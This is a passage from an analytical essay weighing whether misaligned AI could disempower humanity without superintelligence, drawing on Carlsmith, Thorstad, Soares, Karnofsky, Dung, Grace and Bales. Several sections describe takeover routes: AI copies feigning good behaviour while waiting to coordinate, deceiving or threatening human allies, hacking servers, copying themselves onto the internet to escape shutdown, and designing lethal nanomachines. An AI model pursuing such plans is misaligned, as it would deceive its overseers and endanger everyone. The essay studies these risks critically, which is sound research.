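2. To justify that credence, he must show that misaligned AI systems could take power from nearly everyone, against opposition, and keep it permanently.
3. AI systems that are not vastly superhuman could not do this.
4. So the credence is justified only if vastly superhuman systems are likely enough to exist in time.
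5. Carlsmith's first four premises do not include this forecast.
6. So his argument relies on an unstated premise, that vastly superhuman AI will exist in time.

The arithmetic supports step 1. If the credence in disempowerment were 10 percent instead of 40, and the others stayed the same, the total would fall by three quarters, to about 1.3 percent. That might still be worth worrying about.

Step 2 overstates what Carlsmith must show, because people might hand over much of the power themselves, and the systems would then meet serious opposition only late, if at all. But step 2 takes the word "permanently" from Carlsmith's own premise, and permanence is a demanding condition. AI systems near human level might gain control and lose it twenty years later to a revolt or to better systems that people had built. Permanence is easier to imagine if the systems keep improving once they are in charge,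 but that scenario again involves vastly superhuman AI, though only after the takeover.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, which claims much more than Thorstad has established. He supports the weaker claim that nobody has yet shown how less-than-superhuman systems could disempower humanity. Step 4 doesn't follow from that claim, because the credence would lack support but somebody could still supply an argument about such systems. Step 3 also treats all systems below "vastly superhuman" alike, although a system could comfortably outperform the best people at science, strategy and persuasion without being orders of magnitude more intelligent than they are.

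Step 5 is true, but it doesn't lead to step 6, because of the way conditional credences work. Write E for a world in which the first four premises have come true, D for disempowerment, and V for the arrival of vastly superhuman AI in time to bring it about. Then

P(D | E) = P(V | E) × P(D | V, E) + P(not V | E) × P(D | not V, E).

Carlsmith puts the left-hand side at 40 percent. He can give V whatever probability he thinks it deserves, without assuming it is true. But if step 3 is correct, the last term is zero, so the 40 percent must come entirely from worlds with vastly superhuman AI. Since P(D | V, E) cannot exceed 1, P(V | E) must be at least 40 percent. If vastly superhuman systems would succeed only 80 percent of the time, P(V | E) must be 50 percent.

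So someone who accepts step 3 and keeps Carlsmith's number is committed to a fairly bold forecast that Carlsmith never states. A better version of the charge is that he left out an estimate, which he could supply, rather than a premise.

### Carlsmith's wording as evidence

Carlsmith's report gives the stronger charge some support, because its backdrop describes more capable systems than its premises require. The abstract introduces the six premises as an argument about "agents of this kind", meaning agents much more intelligent than us. Carlsmith also writes that nuclear contamination isn't trying to spread, "especially not with greater intelligence than the humans trying to contain it".

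However, he uses "more intelligent" to mean better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering, which is looser than Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. He also doubts that intelligence leads directly to control. He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

In a footnote, Thorstad suggests that groups, culture and technology may explain human dominance better than individual intelligence does. If so, people have an advantage because they already have the institutions and the machines, but a large population of well-organised AI systems might also gain control without any one of them being brilliant.

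Four of his remarks bear most directly on the charge, and they support different kinds of dependence.

| What Carlsmith grants | Level or speed | Dependence it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The backdrop to the argument is the danger of building agents *much* more intelligent than humans. | Level | Evidential, for readers who find the premises plausible because of this picture |
| The backdrop may require fuller automation of human cognitive abilities than the APS definition does. | Level | Evidential, but on AI that can do most of what people do, which is less than superintelligence |
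| The APS bar is closer to necessary than sufficient for danger. | Level | Probabilistic, on systems above the minimum, though he does not say how far above |
| Disempowerment is less of a foregone conclusion in slower takeoffs. | Speed | Probabilistic, on faster takeoffs |

None of these remarks makes superintelligence a logical premise. In the one about slower takeoffs, Carlsmith is comparing speeds and concedes nothing about superintelligence, since a slow takeoff could still end in it. A person who accepts the remark should lower the 40 percent for gradual scenarios, but can't infer from it how to adjust the figure for scenarios in which AI stops near human level.

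The remark about necessary and sufficient conditions is more useful to a critic. Carlsmith adds that stronger capability thresholds have less of this problem. If some APS systems pose little threat even in large numbers, the 40 percent is an average over dangerous and fairly harmless cases, so his credence for the dangerous ones must be above 40 percent. He does not describe what the dangerous systems can do, which is the detail Thorstad wants.

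### Carlsmith's answer to Aschenbrenner

Carlsmith went further in his replies to Open Philanthropy's reviewers of the draft. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, thought correction would be much easier than Carlsmith supposed. In his view, the doom scenarios rely either on "foom", slang for sudden runaway improvement, or on many systems deceiving people in the same way for a long time.

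Aschenbrenner's best example was China, which he described as badly misaligned by his standards, with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, and as probably seeking power. Other countries nonetheless keep it in check. He expected people to keep AI in check too, because they would have specialised defensive systems, could set one AI against another, and could physically cut off a rogue system's computing power. He suggested that the US Navy could stop shipments of chips and that missiles could destroy the data centres.

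Carlsmith replied by distinguishing two scenarios. In one, a single misaligned system becomes much smarter and more capable than everyone else and takes over the world. In the other, misaligned systems *in general* become much smarter and more capable than people, even when people cooperate as well as they realistically can and use the tools they still control. He said his report is mainly about the second scenario, which requires neither foom nor a single winner. As an example, he imagined powerful systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. They hold one another in check, as Aschenbrenner's rival powers do, but no human institution can compete with any of them.

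This answers the China example well. Countries can balance one another while people stay in charge, because countries consist of people. If all the great powers were AI systems, the same balance would leave humanity without power.

But Carlsmith's reply does assume that AI ends up far more capable than humans, even though his main concern needs neither an intelligence explosion nor a single dominant system. In a footnote to the report, he mentions a notion related to superintelligence, cognitive performance that in some loose sense exceeds that of all human civilisation. The systems in his reply come close to this. Together they outclass people along with their organisations and tools, although no single system has to. He also finds it plausible that one actor comes to dominate, because a leading actor, possibly a misaligned AI system, might turn its lead into something like a decisive strategic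 advantage.

Carlsmith then considers how people might remain competitive. They could build aligned systems as capable as the misaligned ones, which he thinks would be great if it can be done. Or they could rely on other advantages, such as better cybersecurity, control of computing power, existing armies and less agentic AI tools. He calls relying on these advantages mostly "a temporary fix if it works at all", at least if the leading systems keep growing more capable and people neither learn to align them nor coordinate very well. Somebody who is certain that AI will level off near the best humans has no reason to expect that continued growth, so for them the fix might last indefinitely.

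Some of his other replies should sway that person a little. He repeats his points about shared alignment failures and people who knowingly use untrustworthy systems. He also argues that a system that copied itself onto the internet and quietly made money might never attract a decisive response, and could become one more problem that the world tolerates. Running a finished system also takes far less computing power than training it, so bombing the largest data centres might come too late.

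These are reasons to expect chronic trouble at almost any level of capability, but not the permanent loss of human control. To argue for permanent loss, Carlsmith tells Aschenbrenner that humans will fall behind and stay behind. The hidden-premise charge is most convincing here, provided that it is about evidence and the premise is a large and growing lead over humanity, not an intelligence explosion.

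### What humanity would have to lose

Whether disempowerment requires superintelligence depends partly on what disempowerment means. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems gain a great deal of power and asks whether people would lose power as a result. Thorstad cites him for doubts about the disempowerment premise.

Bales shows that assuming AI systems' gain in power must be humanity's loss confuses two kinds of power. Power *over* people is the ability to make them do things they otherwise wouldn't, and if an AI system has it illegitimately, people are disempowered by definition. Power *to* do things can grow without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, becomes rich and also leaves other people better able to live as they wish. Carlsmith's definition concerns this second kind, since he defines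 power as whatever helps many different agents achieve many different objectives. A further argument is therefore needed to show that humanity would lose power if AI systems sought it in his sense.

Bales distinguishes three losses that people might suffer. In *domination*, AI systems hold illegitimate power over them. In *incapacitation*, people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, including the ability to get food and shelter and to form relationships. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity as a whole loses its influence over the course of civilisation. One loss can occur without another. For example, a population might live comfortably while AI systems made every decision that shaped the future.

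Domination is the easiest of these to reach. It means here that AI systems could control people, whether or not they ever did. Bales thinks they plausibly could if they were capable and numerous enough, ran crucial military and economic systems, and used that position to gain wealth, technology and political power. None of these conditions requires a vastly superhuman mind.

Carlsmith's fifth premise comes closest to permanent disenfranchisement, and Bales finds it harder to establish. An AI system with limited goals, such as giving advice on a single stock trade, would gain little from controlling civilisation. It would more plausibly seek control if its goals stretched far into the future and required vast resources. Even then, force might be a poor method. People would retaliate with whatever AI they still controlled, and if there were several powerful systems, people might ally with some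 against others. An AI system might do better by trading with people, although Bales allows that economic pressure and manipulation could also disempower them.

He also finds that greater capability doesn't always strengthen the case. One route he examines is that AI takes control of people to use them or to neutralise them as a threat. A weak system can't gain that control, while a vastly superior one may have no use for people's labour and little to fear from them. This route therefore works best in a middle range of capability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A superintelligence that ignored people could still harm them by taking the resources they need or transforming their environment.

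Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting such empowerment is speculative. This supports Thorstad's claim that more argument is needed. It gives less support to the charge of a hidden premise, because AI systems could be powerful without being highly intelligent. A population of moderately capable systems could be extremely powerful if people had given it control of their armies and factories.

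The philosopher Ben Levinstein raised related points when he reviewed Carlsmith's draft. He wanted more attention to the balance between aligned and misaligned AI, the advantages other than intelligence that people might have, and the possibility that people would give AI power voluntarily. The first two make disempowerment look harder for systems of ordinary ability, and the last makes it look easier.

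### Thorstad's 2026 paper

In his June 2026 paper, Thorstad mostly sets this dispute aside and attacks the premises about motivation. He argues that the case made by Carlsmith and others requires AI systems to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity, but that the usual arguments show only that power is useful. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

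Thorstad lists some objections that he won't pursue, including doubts about whether anyone can build systems "powerful enough to disempower humanity by 2070", for which he cites his own paper on the singularity hypothesis. He treats these doubts as objections to Possibility, Carlsmith's first premise, but the shortened version of that premise he quotes requires only "relevantly powerful" systems.

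That wording allows a sharper version of the hidden-premise charge. If "relevantly powerful" means what the 2021 report means by an APS system, then Carlsmith's 65 percent applies to the first premise, but the fifth needs an argument that systems that may be only just past that bar could disempower everyone. If it means powerful enough to disempower humanity, the fifth premise is much easier to defend, but the 65 percent no longer applies, because Carlsmith gave it for a lower bar. A reader who switches from the first meaning to the second wrongly applies the 65 percent to the more powerful systems. Carlsmith's definition of APS systems prevents this mistake only if the reader still has it in mind at the fifth premise.

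Carlsmith has since conceded that capability matters to the motivation premises as well. He wrote, in reply to a critic of one of his later essays, that he has no very clean argument for expecting dangerous power-seeking from AI systems that couldn't take over very easily by a wide variety of methods. For those systems he offers a list of difficulties, which worry him more the easier takeover becomes. He thinks something closer to the classic argument applies once takeover is very easy. So a critic who doubts that AI will ever be that strong can use that doubt to challenge the third and fourth premises, before reaching the question of disempowerment.

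## The view that superhuman AI is needed but an intelligence explosion is not

If only AI far above human level could disempower humanity, that counts against Carlsmith's estimate only if such AI is unlikely to arrive in time. Some of the people most worried about AI base their case on such systems, and they expect developers to build them with or without an intelligence explosion.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took this view when he reviewed Carlsmith's report. He published his remarks, with Carlsmith's replies, as *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He gave the premises of Carlsmith's three-premise version 85, 95 and 95 percent, where Carlsmith had 65, 35 and 20, so he put the risk at 77 percent instead of about 5. (He also thought that multiplying a string of premises tends to make the answer too low.)

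### The AI that Soares and Yudkowsky have in mind

Soares cares mainly about whether an AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage. A system that makes a lot of money on the stock market worries him far less than one that could wipe out humanity in an afternoon. In his example, an AI designs tiny machines that spread unnoticed into everybody's bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. He thinks this would take little more than sufficiently deep, high-quality thinking. Ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, show that molecular factories are possible, and a system with an internet connection could hire people to do the physical work.

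He also expects an AI's abilities to jump as its thinking improves. An AI that has worked out 90 percent of the design for such machines doesn't get machines that are 90 percent as effective. He says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours from six-year-olds.

Carlsmith doubted the first of these points. He noted that Microsoft Word would also be much worse with a tenth of it missing, yet it improved version by version, and that the first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet. He found the example of the six-year-olds more convincing, because the quality of thinking might change sharply between one size of model and the next. He also said that it is harder to explain how an AI could take over without nanotechnology, biotechnology and nearly unlimited hacking, because it would have to win through persuasion, economic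 productivity or conventional weapons. This gives considerable support to Thorstad, who doubts that such ordinary powers would be enough. Soares replied that the more exotic powers are easily sufficient.

Carlsmith asked whether recursive self-improvement, or AI speeding up AI research more generally, was important to Soares's picture. According to Rob Bensinger's summary of the reply, Soares thinks an AI that has escaped control may become more dangerous surprisingly quickly by improving itself. But if developers reach dangerous AI through something like today's machine learning, his expectations "do not strongly rely on" earlier AI having sped up the work. He thinks the endgame has begun by the time AI can contribute much to AI research. AI's contributions may determine whether the endgame lasts three months or three years, but he thinks survival depends much more on how well people have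 prepared.

Speed matters more in Soares's argument about warning shots. He doubts that many systems will be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. If abilities jump, developers might pass through the range between the two in a weekend, and people would have few damaging failures to learn from. This requires capability to rise quickly through that range, but it doesn't require AI to improve AI. Carlsmith sympathised, and said he was considering changing his credence in the disempowerment premise to reflect a closer link between trillion-dollar damage and full disempowerment.

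Even so, Carlsmith expected developers to have years of experience with APS systems before the most dangerous ones arrived. He imagined an AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a bioweapon before people stop it, and he could readily see this leading to bans on research and threats to bomb large computing clusters. Soares agreed that such a partial catastrophe might change minds, but thought it was unlikely because it would have to fall within a narrow range. If progress is slow enough to produce one, his argument depends on his low opinion of governments. He called the coronavirus a ten-trillion-dollar warning shot about pandemics and bet that it wouldn't even end gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling.

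Soares and Yudkowsky made the case to a wider public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Resources for Chapter 6*, the online supplement to the chapter "We'd Lose", is about the difficulty of containing or keeping up with superintelligent AI, so the AI they have in mind is well above human level. In another part of the supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they write that their argument requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world "until they surpass us". They think it decently likely that an AI will improve itself to superintelligence at unprecedented speed, but their argument doesn't depend on it. Yudkowsky's earlier *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) was about the intelligence explosion itself.

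Yudkowsky and Soares see the problem as urgent because small steps can have large effects. A nuclear reaction dies out if each neutron produces slightly less than one more, and runs away if it produces slightly more than one. Human brains have much the same layout as chimpanzee brains but are three or four times larger. They reached that size gradually, yet only humans went to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody knows where such thresholds lie for AI. If there is one, takeoff could be fast even if AI does not speed up AI research. *Foom & Doom 1* describes a similar possibility, in which a new and fairly simple kind of AI needs so little research to become superintelligent that takeoff would probably be extremely sharp even without recursive self-improvement.

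Yudkowsky and Soares also say that takeoff speed doesn't affect the outcome, which is harder to accept. An AI that can defeat humanity is just as dangerous if it took fifty years to build, but people might learn how to align it in that time. Soares himself would give humanity much better odds if artificial general intelligence arrived after 2070. According to a Lawfare review, their book leaves three questions open: what happens before the first superhuman AI, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

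### Why human ability is probably not a ceiling

This view requires that AI can go well past human level. Carlsmith argues that human cognitive abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit", because they depend on a brain with very particular constraints. Some of his comparisons come from Bostrom.

| | Human brains | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling rate | Neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second. | Processors reach about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times more. |
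| Signal speed | Nerve signals travel at most some hundreds of metres a second. | Optical signals can travel at 300 million metres a second, about a million times faster. |
| Size and energy | The brain has to fit in a skull and runs on about 20 watts. | A supercomputer can fill a warehouse. |
| Endurance | People tire within hours and decline over decades. | Hardware need not tire, and people can replace its parts. |
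| Copying | Nobody can duplicate a brain or easily edit one. | People can copy and edit software, and move information between copies. |

He adds that cognitive ability varies widely among people and between species, and that machines already beat people at arithmetic and many games. It would be odd if the best human minds were at the limit of what is possible.

A computer that signals ten million times faster than a neuron won't necessarily think ten million times faster, let alone ten million times better, because a processor cycle and a firing neuron do different amounts of work. Copying is a more certain advantage because it requires no further discovery. Once one system can do a job, its owners can run as many copies as their hardware allows, and some writers think that large numbers of human-level systems would be dangerous enough.

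AI progress might also stall far below the limits set by physics, and Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists several possible reasons. The best silicon chips and neural networks may fall well short of the best possible computers and algorithms. Training data omit much of what people know, especially what they never put into words. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems whose answers a program can check, and Ord warns that performance may level off where no such check exists. Political strategy and persuasion seem harder to check this way than mathematics, so AI could far exceed human level in some fields but stay close to it in others that matter for taking power.

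### A thousandfold gain without acceleration

Thorstad argues that even exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. In one of his examples, intelligence doubles every two years and so grows a thousandfold in twenty. That example also supports the view that superhuman AI could arrive without an explosion.

Suppose AI reaches human level in 2030 and intelligence can be measured in multiples. If AI's intelligence then doubled every two years, it would double ten times by 2050, making AI about a thousand times as intelligent as people. This would happen at a constant growth rate, twenty years before Carlsmith's deadline.

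| Constant growth from 2030 | Level in 2070 (human level = 1) | Year it passes 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year | 2.2 | about 2379 |
| 6 percent a year | 10 | about 2149 |
| Doubling every four years (19 percent a year) | 1,024 | 2070 |
| Doubling every two years (41 percent a year) | about 1 million | 2050 |

Thorstad calls sustained exponential growth a very strong assumption, and he counts both prolonged exponential growth and hyperbolic growth as forms of the singularity hypothesis. On his view, anyone who relies on the forty years of doubling in the bottom row has to argue for it. The arithmetic shows only that the growth doesn't have to accelerate.

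But disempowerment might require much less than a thousandfold gain. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) uses "superhuman" for systems only somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Capabilities growing 6 percent a year would pass that level early and reach ten times human level by 2070.

### Thorstad's objections applied to slow growth

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt explosive growth. The first, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, has less force against more modest claims. Predicting that AI will be clearly better than people at most things by 2070 requires less evidence than predicting that it will be thousands of times more intelligent than people within months of matching them.

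He then argues that good ideas get harder to find as more of them are found. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

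Yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years throughout that last period, because companies put in so much more labour and capital. An equation from the economist Charles Jones, which Ord discusses, explains how this can happen:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers grows at a constant rate n, technology eventually grows at the constant rate λn/β. A larger β slows this growth but does not stop it while the number of researchers keeps rising.

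An eighteenfold rise in effort over 43 years is about 7 percent a year. Suppose that improving AI is much harder than improving chips was, so that each doubling of intelligence requires twice as much effort as the last. If the equation applies to intelligence, effort that rises by 7 percent a year would still yield a fifteenfold gain in forty years. Thorstad considers such increases unsustainable, and he may be right if people have to do all the research. AI systems could do more of it, but the forecast would then rely on AI improving AI, if only enough to keep growth steady. Thorstad acknowledges that this problem may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

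Thorstad's next objection concerns bottlenecks. If programmers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm as much as they like but can't speed up the rest, the whole will run at most ten times faster. Mines, chip factories and power stations also take time to build. This is a strong objection to a takeoff within days or months, but a much weaker one over forty years, which is long enough to build many factories. So far computing power has kept growing quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that additions to the world's AI computing capacity are doubling every nine months. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Thorstad also raises the possibility that search methods and neural networks are already near the best achievable performance,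 which would limit slow growth too.

Physical limits on how capable AI can get apply equally to fast and slow growth. Thorstad's examples are circuits that overheat, chip factories that cost billions of dollars, and transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. These make it hard to continue one particular way of improving computers. They would undermine the disempowerment premise only if they stopped AI near human level, which seems unlikely because a human brain runs on 20 watts. They are a much better reason to doubt the millionfold gain in the table.

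Thorstad's last objection is the strongest against the growth example. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that computing power grew exponentially in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, while performance grew only linearly. If intelligence behaves the same way, doubling the hardware every two years won't double intelligence every two years, and a thousandfold gain may never come. But linear improvement can still surpass human level, as it did in chess and Go, where programs now beat every human player.

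One can therefore accept all of Thorstad's objections to an explosion and still expect AI to become superhuman. Ord's analysis supports Thorstad on the most extreme kind of explosion, in which growth becomes infinite in finite time, as in Bostrom's model. This requires each round of improvement to take less time than the last, with no minimum. Ord thinks this is highly unlikely because designing and training a model always takes some time. But he points out that AI research could make progress ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve. That would mean a decade's progress every year, which could be very dangerous without being an explosion in Thorstad's sense.

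### Multiples of intelligence and the measured trend

Thorstad doubts the growth example's assumption that "a thousand times more intelligent" means something. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, so anyone who thinks that intelligence grows in proportion to hardware must say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He asks people who make such claims to explain what they mean by intelligence and why that much more of it would bring godlike powers.

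His own evidence has a similar problem. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Ord notes that a program whose rating rises linearly is improving exponentially when measured by its odds against a fixed opponent. A gain of 1,200 points multiplies those odds by a thousand. So whether progress in chess has been linear or exponential depends on the scale, and Ord sees little agreement about which scale is natural for intelligence in general.

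People who hold the superhuman view don't need to say how many times more intelligent than humans AI will be. Carlsmith compares intelligence to the quality of houses. Houses vary in many ways, but a mansion can still be better than a shack. The claim that AI will outperform people at research, strategy and persuasion is a comparison of this kind. It is less precise than the growth table, but the table's precision depends on a unit that nobody has defined.

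The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, has the same limitation. It combines results from many tests into one score for each AI model. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning a score of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and the index has no maximum. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, which Bogaart and colleagues say was above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

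The index's zero point is arbitrary, so the ratio of 174 to 150 does not mean that Fable is 16 percent more intelligent than GPT-5, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Differences are more meaningful, since Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When it launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon that the research organisation METR measures, which is the length of the tasks that a model can complete. If that still holds, the 24 points between GPT-5 and Fable represent a gain of about 28 times in task length. Neither the 16 percent gain nor the 28-fold gain over those fifteen months measures how much more intelligent the models have become.

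A single score also hides differences between fields. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives the model 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Ord similarly argues that a model could complete tasks of unlimited length on METR's test and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

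The trend is still evidence against an early plateau. But developers already use AI to write code and run experiments for its successors, so the trend can't show how far AI would advance without that help.

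## The view that many human-level systems would be enough

AI systems that never become much more capable than the best humans could still outnumber people, because software is easy to copy. Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, that this could be enough for them to defeat humanity. By "defeat" he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He finds the older story about an AI with cognitive superpowers plausible, but he thinks the danger would remain even if AI systems had roughly the same abilities as people.

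### From one training run to 300 million copies

Karnofsky imagines that around 2036 a developer builds one AI system that can do more or less anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain and other biological reference points to estimate how much computation such a system would need. Karnofsky assumes 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 operations a second for running one copy:

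10^30 operations ÷ 10^14 operations per second = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

The computing power used to create the first system could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is over a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. These comparisons may understate the labour available, because a copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000.

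The number of copies depends on the ratio of the computation used for training to the computation needed to run each copy, and both figures are very uncertain. Karnofsky's running figure is about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and his training figure is about ten times her central estimate of what developers could afford in 2036. Her central values for that year give about 3 million copies. Karnofsky notes that her central forecast has this kind of AI arriving later, which would strengthen his argument further. If training took less computation, the first population would be smaller. A thousandth of Karnofsky's training figure, with the same running figure, would give about 300,000 copies.

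A large population of AI copies could appear almost at once without AI doing AI research, because the computers to run them would already exist when the first system was ready, as in Bostrom's hardware overhang. Karnofsky adds that the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could find ways to run more copies on the same hardware, which might make their number explode. His example doesn't require vastly superhuman ability, but it still involves a fast takeoff in population instead of intelligence.

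Some of that speed comes from his simplifying assumption that human-level AI arrives as a single system. If AI improves gradually, people will already have many slightly weaker systems by then, and will have had time both to build defences and to become dependent on AI.

### The steps to defeat

Karnofsky assumes that the systems coordinate to overthrow humanity, because he is asking only whether they could succeed. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled people on another planet who try to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

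In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies run vast numbers of AI systems because it is profitable, and gradually give them a part in business decisions and perhaps control of vehicles, robots and military drones. The systems mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together, much as future revolutionaries mostly avoid hopeless attacks on the government. Because people could find their servers and switch them off, the systems need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a place where they can safely run servers and factories.

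The AI systems might get a base through human allies, whom they pay, deceive or threaten, and who rent servers and buy land in their own names. They might exploit security holes in a company's computers and pursue their own plans while appearing to do the company's work. They might also strike a deal with a government, or defend a site with military equipment they already operate. From such a base they could make money, build robots and weapons, and recruit more allies, until people hesitated to attack them, as countries hesitate to attack many small states today. Once they were strong enough to go on the offensive, AI systems elsewhere would join in, and people would struggle to use their own servers and robots.

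Keeping human-level AI rare might not prevent this. Karnofsky describes a world with plenty of computing power and few AI systems using it as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks", a phrase he borrows from the researcher Carl Shulman. One system that hacked into enough servers could copy itself, earn money and rent more servers.

Karnofsky's account partly provides the detailed argument that Thorstad asked for, since it starts from hacking, money and persuasion. It is least detailed at the end, where he suggests that the systems might win by using overwhelming military equipment, infiltrating the world's computers or using biological weapons, but does not work through any of these. He calls the whole account speculative.

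### Dung's argument for disempowerment by 2100

The philosopher Leonard Dung defends a stronger conclusion, that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, most likely by causing extinction. His argument has four substantive premises:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If they are able to build it, they will.
3. If they build it, some of it will be misaligned.
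4. If some of it is misaligned, some of that AI will try to disempower humanity.

Dung says that the first premise needs neither superintelligence nor an intelligence explosion. He thinks AGI, which he defines as AI that is better than people at virtually every cognitive task, though not necessarily by a wide margin, would typically be capable enough. He thinks many systems that surpassed people only in some fields that confer power, a category he takes from Carlsmith, would be capable enough too. The AI he describes is therefore a little above human level, but many of his reasons resemble Karnofsky's. AI systems don't tire, they can communicate almost instantly, and the hardware used to train one could probably run hundreds of thousands or millions of them. He adds that people may give AI control of infrastructure and weapons, and that AI may help to design better AI.

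Dung uses "capable" to mean that the AI would succeed if it tried. This makes the last step of his argument, from trying to succeeding, almost true by definition, so the dispute about Carlsmith's fifth premise becomes a dispute about Dung's first. Most of his detailed evidence for his first premise concerns whether people can build AGI by 2100. He cites Cotra's projection that the computation available for training will grow about ten billionfold between 2025 and 2100. Such growth could make AGI likely without showing that AGI would defeat humanity. To argue that it would, he relies on the advantages above and on the analogy that humans control the planet because they are cognitively superior to other mammals.

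### Grace's two routes and the source of human power

Grace rejects that explanation of human success and, like Thorstad, gives more credit to culture than to individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can easily get drinks from overseas. The Manhattan Project still took about 100,000 people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

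She makes this point against the last step of the usual argument, which she divides into two possibilities. Superhuman AI might destroy humanity rapidly, either because it becomes exceptionally intelligent or because minds only slightly better than ours can find highly destructive ideas. Or it might gradually gain control by accumulating power and resources. An argument for existential risk needs only one of these to be true. Karnofsky's scenario combines both, since his systems accumulate resources for a long time and then attack.

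The Manhattan Project is a good reason to doubt that one slightly superhuman system could quickly build weapons that outclass everyone else's. It is a much weaker objection to Karnofsky's scenario, in which 300 million AI copies would be equivalent to the workforce of 3,000 Manhattan Projects. Grace acknowledges that a set of AI systems might together be more capable than a large number of people.

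She therefore asks how much cognitive labour AI systems would supply in total, and how much of it they would spend on taking power. They probably couldn't take over the world if all of them together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably could if they matched a million human civilisations. Karnofsky's calculation estimates the total but not the share spent on taking power. If 300 million copies secretly put 1 percent of their work into a takeover, that would equal the work of 3 million copies. This is more than the number of personnel in the US armed forces, though the copies would not have the military's weapons.

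Grace also observes that the same argument seems to imply that corporations will end human control of the world, which few people believe. A large corporation pursues goals, outperforms any individual and has interests that differ from everyone else's. The comparison is especially awkward for the many-systems view because a corporation already consists of many human-level minds working together. One can reply that the people who make up a corporation limit what it will do. Grace answers that anyone making the argument about AI must then state this and explain why AI would be different.

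### Whether the copies would act together

Karnofsky says little about how AI systems would coordinate, beyond suggesting that they could open email accounts and write to one another. Communication is probably the easy part of coordination. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), identical AI systems could share even raw learning signals, so one copy's experience would directly improve the rest. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also lists high-speed communication between millions of copies as an advantage. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) points out that large human groups find it hard to act together and can succumb to groupthink.

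Many human-level systems may not share a purpose. Copies of a system that wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible all want the same thing, but copies of a system that wants success for itself are rivals, as two copies of an ambitious politician would be. Systems from different developers may have even less in common. Developers who share a technical problem may all produce misaligned systems, as Carlsmith argues, but those systems need not have the same aims. They might still ally against people if each expected to gain from it.

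A plot is also harder to keep secret when more copies are involved. If each of 300 million copies independently had a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the plot in a given year, about 300 would be expected to reveal it that year. Copies run the same software, so their choices would not be independent, and perhaps all would keep quiet. But that uniformity also helps developers, who can give one copy thousands of staged opportunities to misbehave and learn something about the others. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but replies that civil wars and revolutions have them too, and that people can still go from peace to fighting very quickly when they see a chance to win together.

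### Aligned AI on the human side

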